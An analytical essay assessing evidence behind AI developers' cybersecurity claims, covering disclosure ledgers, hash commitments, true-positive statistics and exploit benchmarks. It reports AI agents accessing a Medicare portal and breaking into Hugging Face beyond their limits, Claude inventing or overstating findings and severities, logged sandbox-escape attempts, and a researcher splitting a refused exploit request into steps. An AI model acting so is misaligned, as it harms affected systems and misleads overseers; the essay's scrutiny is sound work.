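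Threat reports normally include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and malicious files that attackers used, so that other organisations can check their own records for them. Anthropic published none, and a security researcher who blogs as djnn objected that readers therefore could not verify the story. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical details. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could.

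Anthropic corrected one error the day after publication. It had written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also tempered the report's main claim by noting that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

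Indicators could have helped to confirm that the attacks took place, and perhaps who was behind them, but they cannot show how much of the work a model did. To check that, an outsider would need the attackers' session records and a definition of what Anthropic counted, because counting commands, hours or decisions could give very different percentages. Even complete session records would omit work done outside Claude, such as the work people did to choose the targets and build the software framework that directed Claude.

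Anthropic had reason to be careful with the session records, which could identify victims and give other attackers prompts to copy. A list of the attackers' servers need not reveal victims or prompts, although investigators sometimes ask companies to delay publishing such a list. Anthropic could also have let an outside firm check the 80 to 90% figure by counting the actions in the records under a confidentiality agreement and publishing its method with the result.

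### When incidents become public

When a developer's own model causes an accident, the developer may be the only one who knows. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through software tools with little supervision) accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access.

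For the first part of that period, OpenAI did not know about the incident, and only better monitoring would have helped. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A company needs some time to establish what its agent did, and publishing the details immediately could expose a weakness in the portal or its users' private information. These are good reasons to delay a public announcement but not a private warning, which would let the affected organisation check its records and fix the weakness. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the private warning already comes before the public announcement.

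OpenAI was also slow to notice the accident in July that led it to delay Astra. During a security test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose it. Fortune reports that after the incident OpenAI paused new training for two weeks, added more monitoring of its agents and improved the isolation of its test systems.

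Delays like these affect how people judge a new model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after learning of the Medicare access but a week before telling the government. People who read OpenAI's claims about its agents' safety that day probably did not know about the access.

### Testing without an invitation

Once a model is on sale, researchers can test it without asking the developer, but doing so may break the developer's terms of service. These typically forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what testing those safeguards involves. The company can then close the researcher's account or sue. The artist Reid Southen wrote with Gary Marcus in IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that Midjourney had banned him after he showed that its image generator reproduced scenes from well-known films.

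In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for such researchers. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension. Since a researcher's prompts may look just like an attacker's, they suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance. They also suggested that companies should offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspend. They considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

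If a company promises not to sue researchers, attackers may pose as researchers. Vetting reduces this risk, and the promise would not cover anyone who ignores the reporting rules or causes harm. The company could also continue to block dangerous answers. The promise gives researchers only limited protection, because a company can give up only its own legal claims. It cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or the owner of another system from suing if the researcher damages that system.

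*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, also proposes a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form, and developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the company that hears of it first has little reason to warn its competitors.

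Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper. That year, Anthropic began paying invited researchers for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests. Both companies now offer vetted security professionals versions of their models that refuse fewer requests. These programmes are mainly for people defending their own systems, and the companies still choose who gets in. Researchers they reject can test only the public version, whose refusals may hide most of what the model can do.

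## Checking vulnerabilities that cannot yet be published

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws it said the model had found, because maintainers had not yet fixed them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the model had found over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. They based the estimate on 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The estimate assumed that the remaining findings would hold up equally well.

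Readers had to trust that the hidden reports existed and that the 198 reviewed reports were typical of the rest. Cryptography can help show that a report existed on a given date. Whether the reviewed reports are typical depends on how Anthropic chose them.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same document always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different digest. The April post used a version of SHA-3 with 224-bit digests, usually written as 56 characters.

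A company commits to a report by computing the finished document's digest and publishing only the digest. It releases the document after maintainers have fixed the flaw. Anyone can then compute the released file's digest with the same hash function and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the company had that exact file when it published the digest.

The commitment has to be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the document from the digest, and binding, meaning the company cannot later produce a different document with the same digest. Carlini and colleagues attribute both properties to the difficulty of working backwards from a digest. Strictly, binding requires more, because a dishonest company could write both documents itself and search for a pair with the same digest. With 224-bit digests, this search would take about 2^112 attempts, or around 160 million years on a computer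 making a billion billion attempts per second.

Hiding fails if there are only a few possible documents. Suppose a company commits to a file that contains only the name of the affected program, which everyone knows is one of 680. An attacker can hash all 680 names in an instant and see which digest matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the document before hashing it and to keep that value secret until the release. The attacker then has to guess the random value as well as the name, which is impossible in practice.

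Anthropic's April post listed 15 digests of reports and exploits, whose targets included web browsers, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. The company promised to replace each digest with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. On 17 July the post still showed only the digests, but the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was not until 20 August. A larger limitation is that the post claimed thousands of serious flaws, and nearly all of them had no digest.

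In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues concede that a digest proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could even be empty. An empty file would be easy to spot because anyone can compute its digest, but a page of nonsense would be harder to detect.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

In May, Anthropic started a public ledger of digests that covers many more findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an Oracle engineer's message to a security mailing list, reports that it had about 1,600 entries the next day. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349.

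For each finding, Anthropic writes a file that it keeps hidden and computes the file's digest with SHA-3-512, a version of SHA-3 with longer digests. The file names the project and the location of the flaw, describes the problem, lists the steps to reproduce it, and records when Claude found it. It also contains severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm, and a separate digest of the proof-of-concept code. Anthropic fixes the order and spacing of the fields because one stray space would change the digest and make a genuine file look altered.

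The list of fields does not include a random value. This probably does little harm when the report is complete, since nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if its content is unknown or not part of the commitment, and a file with many empty fields would be easier to guess. Adding a random value would remove this risk with almost no extra work.

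Anthropic reveals each entry in stages. Before it notifies the maintainer, the public sees only the digest and a commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the project's name and the type of flaw, usually with the full file. Because Claude's original severity rating is in that file, Anthropic cannot quietly change it after hearing what the maintainer thinks.

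Anthropic may withdraw an entry if it retracts the finding, if the flaw was already known, or if an edit to the file produced a new digest. It may also mark an entry as a duplicate of another of its findings. In each case the digest stays in the ledger. Without this rule, a company could commit to many guesses, reveal the correct ones and delete the rest. Outsiders can enforce the rule only if they keep copies of the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, they also can't tell whether the reason was a harmless edit or a false alarm, because they see only the digest and the date.

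Commitment dates need similar care. Anthropic (2026) states on its dashboard that they come from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the digest. Suppose an entry appears in the ledger on 26 August with a commitment date of 1 July, and another researcher publishes the same flaw on 10 July. A match would show that Anthropic had the report by 26 August, but not that it had it before 10 July. A dated copy of the ledger on someone else's computer, or a digest lodged with an independent timestamping service, would be better evidence than the commitment date.

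### What a match proves

A match proves that the file existed in its current form when its digest became public, so the company cannot have written the report afterwards or copied it from someone who published the flaw later. Once the file is public, anyone with the right version of the software can follow the report's steps to test whether the flaw is real.

Sealing a severity rating does not make it more accurate. Novelty is also unproven, because other people may have known of the flaw before Anthropic did. Readers also cannot tell from a matching digest how much of the work the model did, because a report written entirely by a person would produce an equally valid one. Proving that a model ran in a particular way would require methods that verify the computation itself. The ledger also includes findings by several Claude models, so an entry is not necessarily a finding by Mythos Preview.

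The ledger of findings also omits runs that found nothing, and its 7,349 entries are fewer than a fifth of the candidates that Anthropic's models had produced by November.

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic's dashboard counts findings at each stage, from when the model first flags a possible vulnerability to when it is fixed. The table compares the latest figures with those from 22 May, most of which appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

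| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Six security firms engaged by Anthropic review findings before they are reported. They reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real flaw, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without this check and warns that they may contain false positives. Direct reports made up 63% of the total in November. In May, Anthropic said it sent them because maintainers had requested them, but the dashboard now lists such requests as only one of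 the reasons.

The dashboard's headline is that Anthropic has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities". As Coopersmith pointed out in May, "disclosed" here means reported to maintainers, not made public. The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of these reports, so the headline also counts many unreviewed findings as vulnerabilities.

Patches are better evidence than reports, because a patch means a maintainer decided that the code needed changing. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported findings, up from 6% in May. Schneier had found the low number of patches suspicious, but Anthropic says that many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and several maintainers had so little time that they asked the company to slow down. An unpatched finding may therefore still be real, and a patch doesn't show that a flaw was serious, since projects also fix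 harmless bugs.

### Why the true-positive rate does not cover the rest

The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings and may also have sent the firms those with the clearest evidence. Echo, a software supply chain company, raised the same objection to the May figures, according to Help Net Security. It thought the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so their success rate might apply only to the best candidates.

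The published counts set limits on the share of candidates that are real. The firms had not reviewed 31,590 candidates. If none of those were real, the rate for the whole list would be 6,009 / 37,966, or about 16%. If all of them were real, it would be (6,009 + 31,590) / 37,966, or about 99%. The true figure is probably not close to either limit, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about findings that no outsider has examined. These limits are also valid only if the firms judged correctly, and Anthropic accepts that they sometimes may not have.

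Anthropic made a similar projection for serious flaws in May. Its models had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4%, as real flaws of that severity. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 and concluded that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 such flaws. This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

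An outsider could narrow the range considerably by choosing a random sample of the unreviewed candidates for review. Suppose reviewers examine 400 of the 31,590 and confirm 300, or 75%. The 95% margin of error for a random sample of this size is about four percentage points, so between 71% and 79% of the unreviewed candidates are probably real. Including the findings the firms have already reviewed gives a range of about 75% to 82% for the whole list. Reviewing the sample would add only 6% to the work the firms had done by November.

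Anthropic would first number every candidate and publish a digest of the complete list. The outsider would then draw the numbers using a source of randomness that neither side controls, such as a public lottery. Because the list would be fixed before the draw, Anthropic could not drop weak candidates after learning which ones the reviewers would see. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a real flaw and how to treat a candidate that nobody can reproduce. The reviewers could work under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals, so attackers would learn nothing about unpatched flaws.

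The main objection is that skilled reviewers are scarce. Checking a random candidate, which may be trivial, takes time away from flaws that endanger users. Anthropic's priorities make sense for protecting people, even though they make its statistics hard to interpret. A sample of a few hundred would limit the time reviewers lose. The outsider could also draw more of it from candidates that Claude rated high or critical, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

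### Totals that did not match

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's figures with one another. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of other sources. But Garrity worked mainly from figures Anthropic had published, so others could repeat his counts.

In June, Garrity (2026) reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger listed only 27 fixed findings, although the dashboard announcement had mentioned 88 published advisories. All 27 had been assigned CVE numbers, but the ledger gave them for only 14. The ledger also omitted CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April and has since added to its public list.

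Ten findings had also passed the 90-day disclosure deadline without appearing in full, and another 168 would reach it within a month. This did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, which allowed extensions and a further delay between a patch and the release of full technical details. Garrity complained that these provisions made it hard to work out when a report was due. Outsiders can't hold the company to its promise to publish if they can't tell whether a report is late.

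He also found that some maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. The security company AISLE, for example, had discovered an OpenSSL vulnerability and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's model may still have found such flaws on its own, but the company cannot take credit for getting them fixed.

Garrity's second analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found that by September the ledger had grown to include 2,736 of what were then 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202 of these, and another 2,096 were with maintainers but had no recorded fix. Anthropic had withdrawn 245, marked two as duplicates and not yet reported 191.

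The dashboard, however, showed 421 patched findings, more than twice the number in the ledger. The site also had separate lists of CVEs and of GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub. The CVE list had 70 entries and the advisory list had 49, but the main ledger contained 82 CVEs and 77 advisories.

Some of these differences may have an innocent cause. Anthropic explains on its dashboard that it leaves an identifier off the lists until the disclosure window has closed and the assigning authority has published the record. This could explain lists that are shorter than the headline totals, but not obviously why two public parts of the same site give different CVE counts.

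Garrity also questioned the 91.4% true-positive rate that Anthropic then claimed, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than the mismatched totals, since a withdrawal can result from an edit to the file, and Anthropic's rate deliberately includes real flaws that someone else had already reported. But unrevealed entries do not include a reason for their withdrawal, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 245 were false alarms.

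Another problem was that Anthropic seldom updated the ledger. Anthropic published it on 22 May and, according to Garrity, added nothing more until a bulk update in late summer. Findings from that update had reveal dates earlier than the day the public could first see them. According to an aggregator's copy of its early text, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* had stated that digests would appear immediately after a security firm confirmed a finding. If Anthropic first published a digest in a bulk update, a later match proves only that the report existed by the day of that update.

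Anthropic does not appear to have answered Garrity directly, but it has corrected some of its figures. In the update of 2 November, the totals for reported findings, acknowledged findings and direct reports were lower than in October. Anthropic explained that many reported findings had duplicated its other findings, and that it had also stopped counting some it had withdrawn. It did not give the size of the correction in that explanation. The duplicates had inflated the number of distinct flaws the company claimed to have reported. Digests alone would not have exposed them, because two different descriptions of the same flaw have different digests.

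### Disagreements over severity

Agreement has been lower in larger or later sets of findings than the 89% that Anthropic reported in April. That figure warranted caution from the start, partly because the company sent its highest-severity findings for review, and agreement is easy when most items deserve the same rating. If two people each rated 90% of the flaws critical and the rest high, choosing at random without looking at the code, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

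The May figures show how many findings stayed high or critical, not how many ratings matched exactly. Of the 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 of those were still high or critical after review. About 31% of the real flaws dropped to medium or low, so exact agreement on them was at most 69%, lower than the April rate.

Echo compared ratings for the 27 published findings that had CVEs at the time. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers. Help Net Security reported that 13 of the 27 ratings were too high and one was too low. The model rated one flaw in Temporal, a system for running automated workflows, as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need privileged internal credentials. The model also rated a flaw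 in the storage system MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium.

VulnCheck found the same tendency in September. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity did not report how individual ratings compared, but the percentages imply that Claude rated at least 40% of these findings high or critical when the maintainer did not.

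Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but they also know how people install it and what access an attacker would need first, which is hard to learn from source code alone. Anthropic's policy is generally to follow the maintainer's rating when the two disagree. Maintainers' ratings exist only for findings they have already handled, so these ratings are not a random sample, and the overall rate of exaggeration could be higher or lower than in these comparisons.

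The disagreements would be easier to resolve if Anthropic published the components of each rating. A CVSS score, for example, depends on whether an attack works over a network, what privileges it requires and what damage it does. In both analyses, Garrity criticised the ledger for leaving these out. If the ledger included them, a reader could see whether Claude had misunderstood the flaw or had assumed an attacker with more access than the maintainer did.

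### What maintainers found

A maintainer can settle questions that an outside firm may get wrong, but the review takes a lot of work. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes verifying each report about curl, a data transfer tool installed on billions of devices, then assessing its importance, writing a fix, tracing when the flaw entered the code and preparing a public notice. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate in 2025, and Stenberg was worried about his colleagues' health.

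Earlier that month, the project had received its first report from Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan and sent him the results. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. curl's security team worked on the report for several hours and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

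Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, but acknowledged that it might do better on other code. He praised other parts of the report, which described about 20 further bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Curl was a difficult target because its developers had tested it for decades and had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs found with other AI tools.

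One success in five findings is also too little evidence to establish a general rate. If curl's findings were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 72%. Anthropic's definition of a true positive also differs from curl's. It includes real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model, so an outside firm might have confirmed some of the findings that curl rejected.

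A real problem may also be unimportant. In another batch of 45 AI-generated findings about curl, 41 (91%) identified real problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into. These findings may be unrelated to Claude, but readers of any developer's true-positive rate need to know whether it counts all problems or only vulnerabilities.

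The Mythos scan also missed flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort found 18 vulnerabilities after the scan, four of medium and 14 of low severity, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. A later release fixed them. A true-positive rate would not reveal missed flaws, because it covers only what the model reported. Testers could estimate how much a model misses by planting known flaws or by comparing several independent searches of the same code.

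Mozilla found many more bugs with Mythos Preview. Version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 security bugs found with the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. More than 100 people contributed code to Firefox's wider effort to fix the recent surge of bugs. This is good evidence that the bugs were real, since Mozilla would have had little reason to spend so much effort on false alarms. Mozilla also made a dozen of its bug reports public earlier than usual so that others could examine them.

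Someone who looked for 271 separate CVEs would not find them, because Mozilla groups the bugs it discovers internally. Three CVEs in Firefox 150 together cover 316 bugs, including some found by other means. On Anthropic's dashboard, by contrast, a single finding may have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory. Readers cannot infer the number of flaws from either count unless they know how the organisation groups them.

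The severity ratings don't show that the model could have used 180 of the bugs to break into a computer. Mozilla usually assigns its high rating based on symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already released, without building an exploit to test whether an attack would work. It assumes that a determined attacker might find a way. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but it provides little evidence about the model's skill at writing exploits.

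It is also unclear how much of the result to credit to the model. Anthropic pointed out that Mozilla had found over ten times as many vulnerabilities as it had in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But in the meantime Mozilla had built its own system for directing the model to particular files, running test cases and removing duplicates. Mozilla credited the improvement to both better models and better methods. Separating their effects would require running the old and new models through the same system on the same version of Firefox.

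Mozilla ran the search itself, so it could see failures as well as successes. Its engineers saw many attempts in the logs to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used before. These attempts all failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to close that route.

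## Replication with other models and public tests

Anthropic's most striking evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models came from a test of exploit-writing. Carlini and colleagues gave the model flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which runs code from web pages. It turned them into working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program in another 29 attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded with the same flaws only twice in several hundred attempts.

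### How many flaws were behind the 181 exploits

The figure of 181 is a count of successful attempts, and many attempts can exploit the same flaw. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the testers ran five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, 250 in total. The model could look through all the crashes and choose which to develop. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, whichever group it had started from.

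Anthropic then repeated the test without the crashes from those two flaws. According to *Section 3*, an online guide that transcribes the system card's charts, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, but it still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts. Overall, it used four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

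A lead of four flaws to one is much smaller than a lead of 181 exploits to two. The larger ratio still matters, because an attacker needs only one way in and Mythos Preview reliably picked out the best flaws and exploited them. But that ratio is a poor guide to how the model would do on a typical new flaw, because it depends heavily on two flaws that were unusually easy to exploit.

Removing those two flaws reversed the order of the older models. In the original test, Opus 4.6 had at least partial success in 15.2% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, another page of the same guide. Without the two flaws, Opus 4.6 dropped to 7.6% and Sonnet 4.6 rose to 12.0%. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had been using its attempts on the two promising flaws without being able to exploit them.

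Another of Anthropic's comparisons covered far more code. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one at grade 3, but neither took complete control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades, about twice as many as either of the other models, and took complete control of ten separate programs. The test is private, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

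### AISLE's tests of small models

Soon after the April announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system. He tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased and published the full transcripts.

Fort gave eight models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He told them that the function handled login credentials from the network and that one length value came from the incoming packet. The models had no tools and one chance to answer. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

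The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the full chain of errors that leads to the crash. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort also told the models which defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the overflow had room for only about 304. None of the models produced Mythos Preview's solution, which was to spread the instructions over several requests. Some produced plausible alternatives, but Fort did not run them. He acknowledged that his tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

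Fort's original tests included one check for false alarms, a short piece of Java code that looks vulnerable but is not. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model tested, correctly classified it as safe, while many larger models did not. But Fort had not tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD function. A reader, Chase Brower, gave it to GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. The test was difficult because the two versions look alike and the prompt may have encouraged the models to find something wrong.

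### Provos's replication

Niels Provos introduced the OpenBSD flaw in 1998. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (April 2026) describes how he looked for it with IronCurtain, his open-source framework. IronCurtain divides an investigation among several AI agents and keeps a journal of what they have tried.

Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, but it could not run OpenBSD inside its container, so it produced no proof. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand. The model wrote a program that tested one function with a huge range of inputs, narrowed the trigger to two values out of 4.3 billion, and crashed a real copy of OpenBSD. Provos knew the flaw was there and does not say how much of the system's code his agents had to search. He later wrote that he had reproduced the result with Opus 4.7 and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

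His searches for unknown flaws are better evidence, because he could not have guided the models towards a known answer. He reports finding previously unknown flaws or significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one, GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old error in how a library allocates memory and wrote a test that confirmed it. A search cost about $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus.

Provos required the models to demonstrate a flaw by running code, which removes many false alarms. But he did not publish how many suspected flaws failed this check. He also withheld the names of the projects until maintainers could respond, so for now readers have to trust him, as they do Anthropic about its unpatched findings.

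His work is also mainly about finding flaws. To establish how severe the library flaw was, he asked Opus 4.7 for a working exploit, but the model refused. He then divided the task into seven steps, and the model completed two before refusing again.

### Finding a flaw without knowing where it is

The main objection to AISLE's tests is that recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE showed its models which code to examine and gave them detailed context.

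False alarms make the difference especially large. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed, and a model flags the flawed one and 1% of the others. Someone has to check about 101 reports to find the one real flaw. If the model instead flagged two-thirds of the sound functions, the rate at which AISLE's models flagged the repaired one, it would produce more than 6,600 reports. Most sound code looks less suspicious than that function did, so the real rate is probably lower, but even 1% creates a lot of work.

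Fort replied that a good search system narrows down the code before the model judges it. Anthropic's procedure does some of this, since a model ranks the files by how likely they are to contain flaws and each agent then concentrates on one file. But those agents could also run the program and look at the rest of the project, and Anthropic had asked them only to find a vulnerability. AISLE's staff, by contrast, chose the function because they knew it was flawed.

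AISLE's *System Over Model* gives a stronger reply. The company built nano-analyzer, a simple open-source tool that scans a codebase without being told where to look. It detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters, and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

*System Over Model, Tested* describes an outsider's later attempt to reproduce this by running the tool on about 50 files with two downloadable models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result, so a single run is weak evidence either way. The choice of files also helped the models somewhat, because FreeBSD is much larger and the person who chose the files knew which part contained the flaw.

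AISLE also compared its public record with Anthropic's, and counted three FreeBSD security advisories credited to each company in or just before April 2026. Nobody knew where those flaws were in advance, so this is a fairer test of discovery. But AISLE has used many models in its work, including Anthropic's, so its record is stronger evidence that the system matters than that small models are enough. The comparison also leaves out how much each company spent on searching.

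Spending also makes it hard to interpret other evidence about how well models find flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI examined public vulnerability records from 21 notable organisations and found that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. It warned that older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws was uncertain and probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity.

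Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, also saw a clear improvement, particularly in the model's ability to combine several flaws into a working proof. The evidence that the model judges severity better is weaker, because maintainers have often rated its findings much lower than it did.

### A fair comparison

Neither AISLE nor Provos tested Mythos Preview alongside the cheaper models. To settle the dispute over discovery, a tester would need to give all the models the same complete codebases and the same plain request to find vulnerabilities. Some codebases should contain a flaw that became public only after every model's training data ended. Others should be repaired versions, so the tester can count false alarms.

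The models should also have the same budget, which could change the outcome considerably. Suppose one search with an expensive model costs $50 and has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, while one search with a cheap model costs $1 and has a 5% chance. For $50, the cheap model can make 50 searches, and if they are independent, it has about a 92% chance of finding the flaw at least once (1 − 0.95^50). This supports Fort's argument that many cheap searches can beat one expensive one.

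However, if each of 50 cheap searches produces two false alarms, someone has to deal with 100 of them, and the cost of that work should count against the budget. Repeated searches also help less if a model makes the same mistake every time.

All the models should have the same tools, such as a debugger and a way to run the program. The tester could then repeat the comparison with each model in the setup that suits it best, since a model can perform below its ability in a shared setup.

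Scorers should not know which model wrote each report, and they should set the scoring rules before the test begins. They should count distinct flaws, because counting successful attempts could produce another figure like 181, and score finding and exploiting them separately. Anthropic would have to cooperate, either by giving the tester access to Mythos Preview or by running it under the tester's supervision.

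### Public exploit tests

Two public tests from May 2026 meet some of these conditions for exploit-writing. They do not measure how well a model finds flaws, because both give the model information about the flaw it has to exploit.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, models received a description, the patch that fixed it and 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. Every model had three tries at each flaw. The test awards credit for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own instructions.

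A program checks each ability, so no human or AI judge has to decide whether an exploit worked. For example, an exploit must show that it can run its own instructions by renaming part of the running program to a random string that the grader has just generated, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The grader repeats its checks three times with different memory layouts. The audit found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit by using them.

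*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggers it and had two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a hidden flag. The researchers switched off standard defences in the main test, then retried the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | ExploitBench: ran its own code (of 41) | ExploitGym: defences off (of 898) | ExploitGym: defences on |
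|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 120 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Opus 4.6, the model in Anthropic's Firefox comparison, succeeded on 15 ExploitGym tasks. The public tests therefore support the claim that Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models at writing exploits. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is less consistent. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the Linux kernel tasks, and Mythos Preview solved 12. The table also excludes exploits that used a different flaw from the intended one, though an attacker could use those too. With those included, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210.

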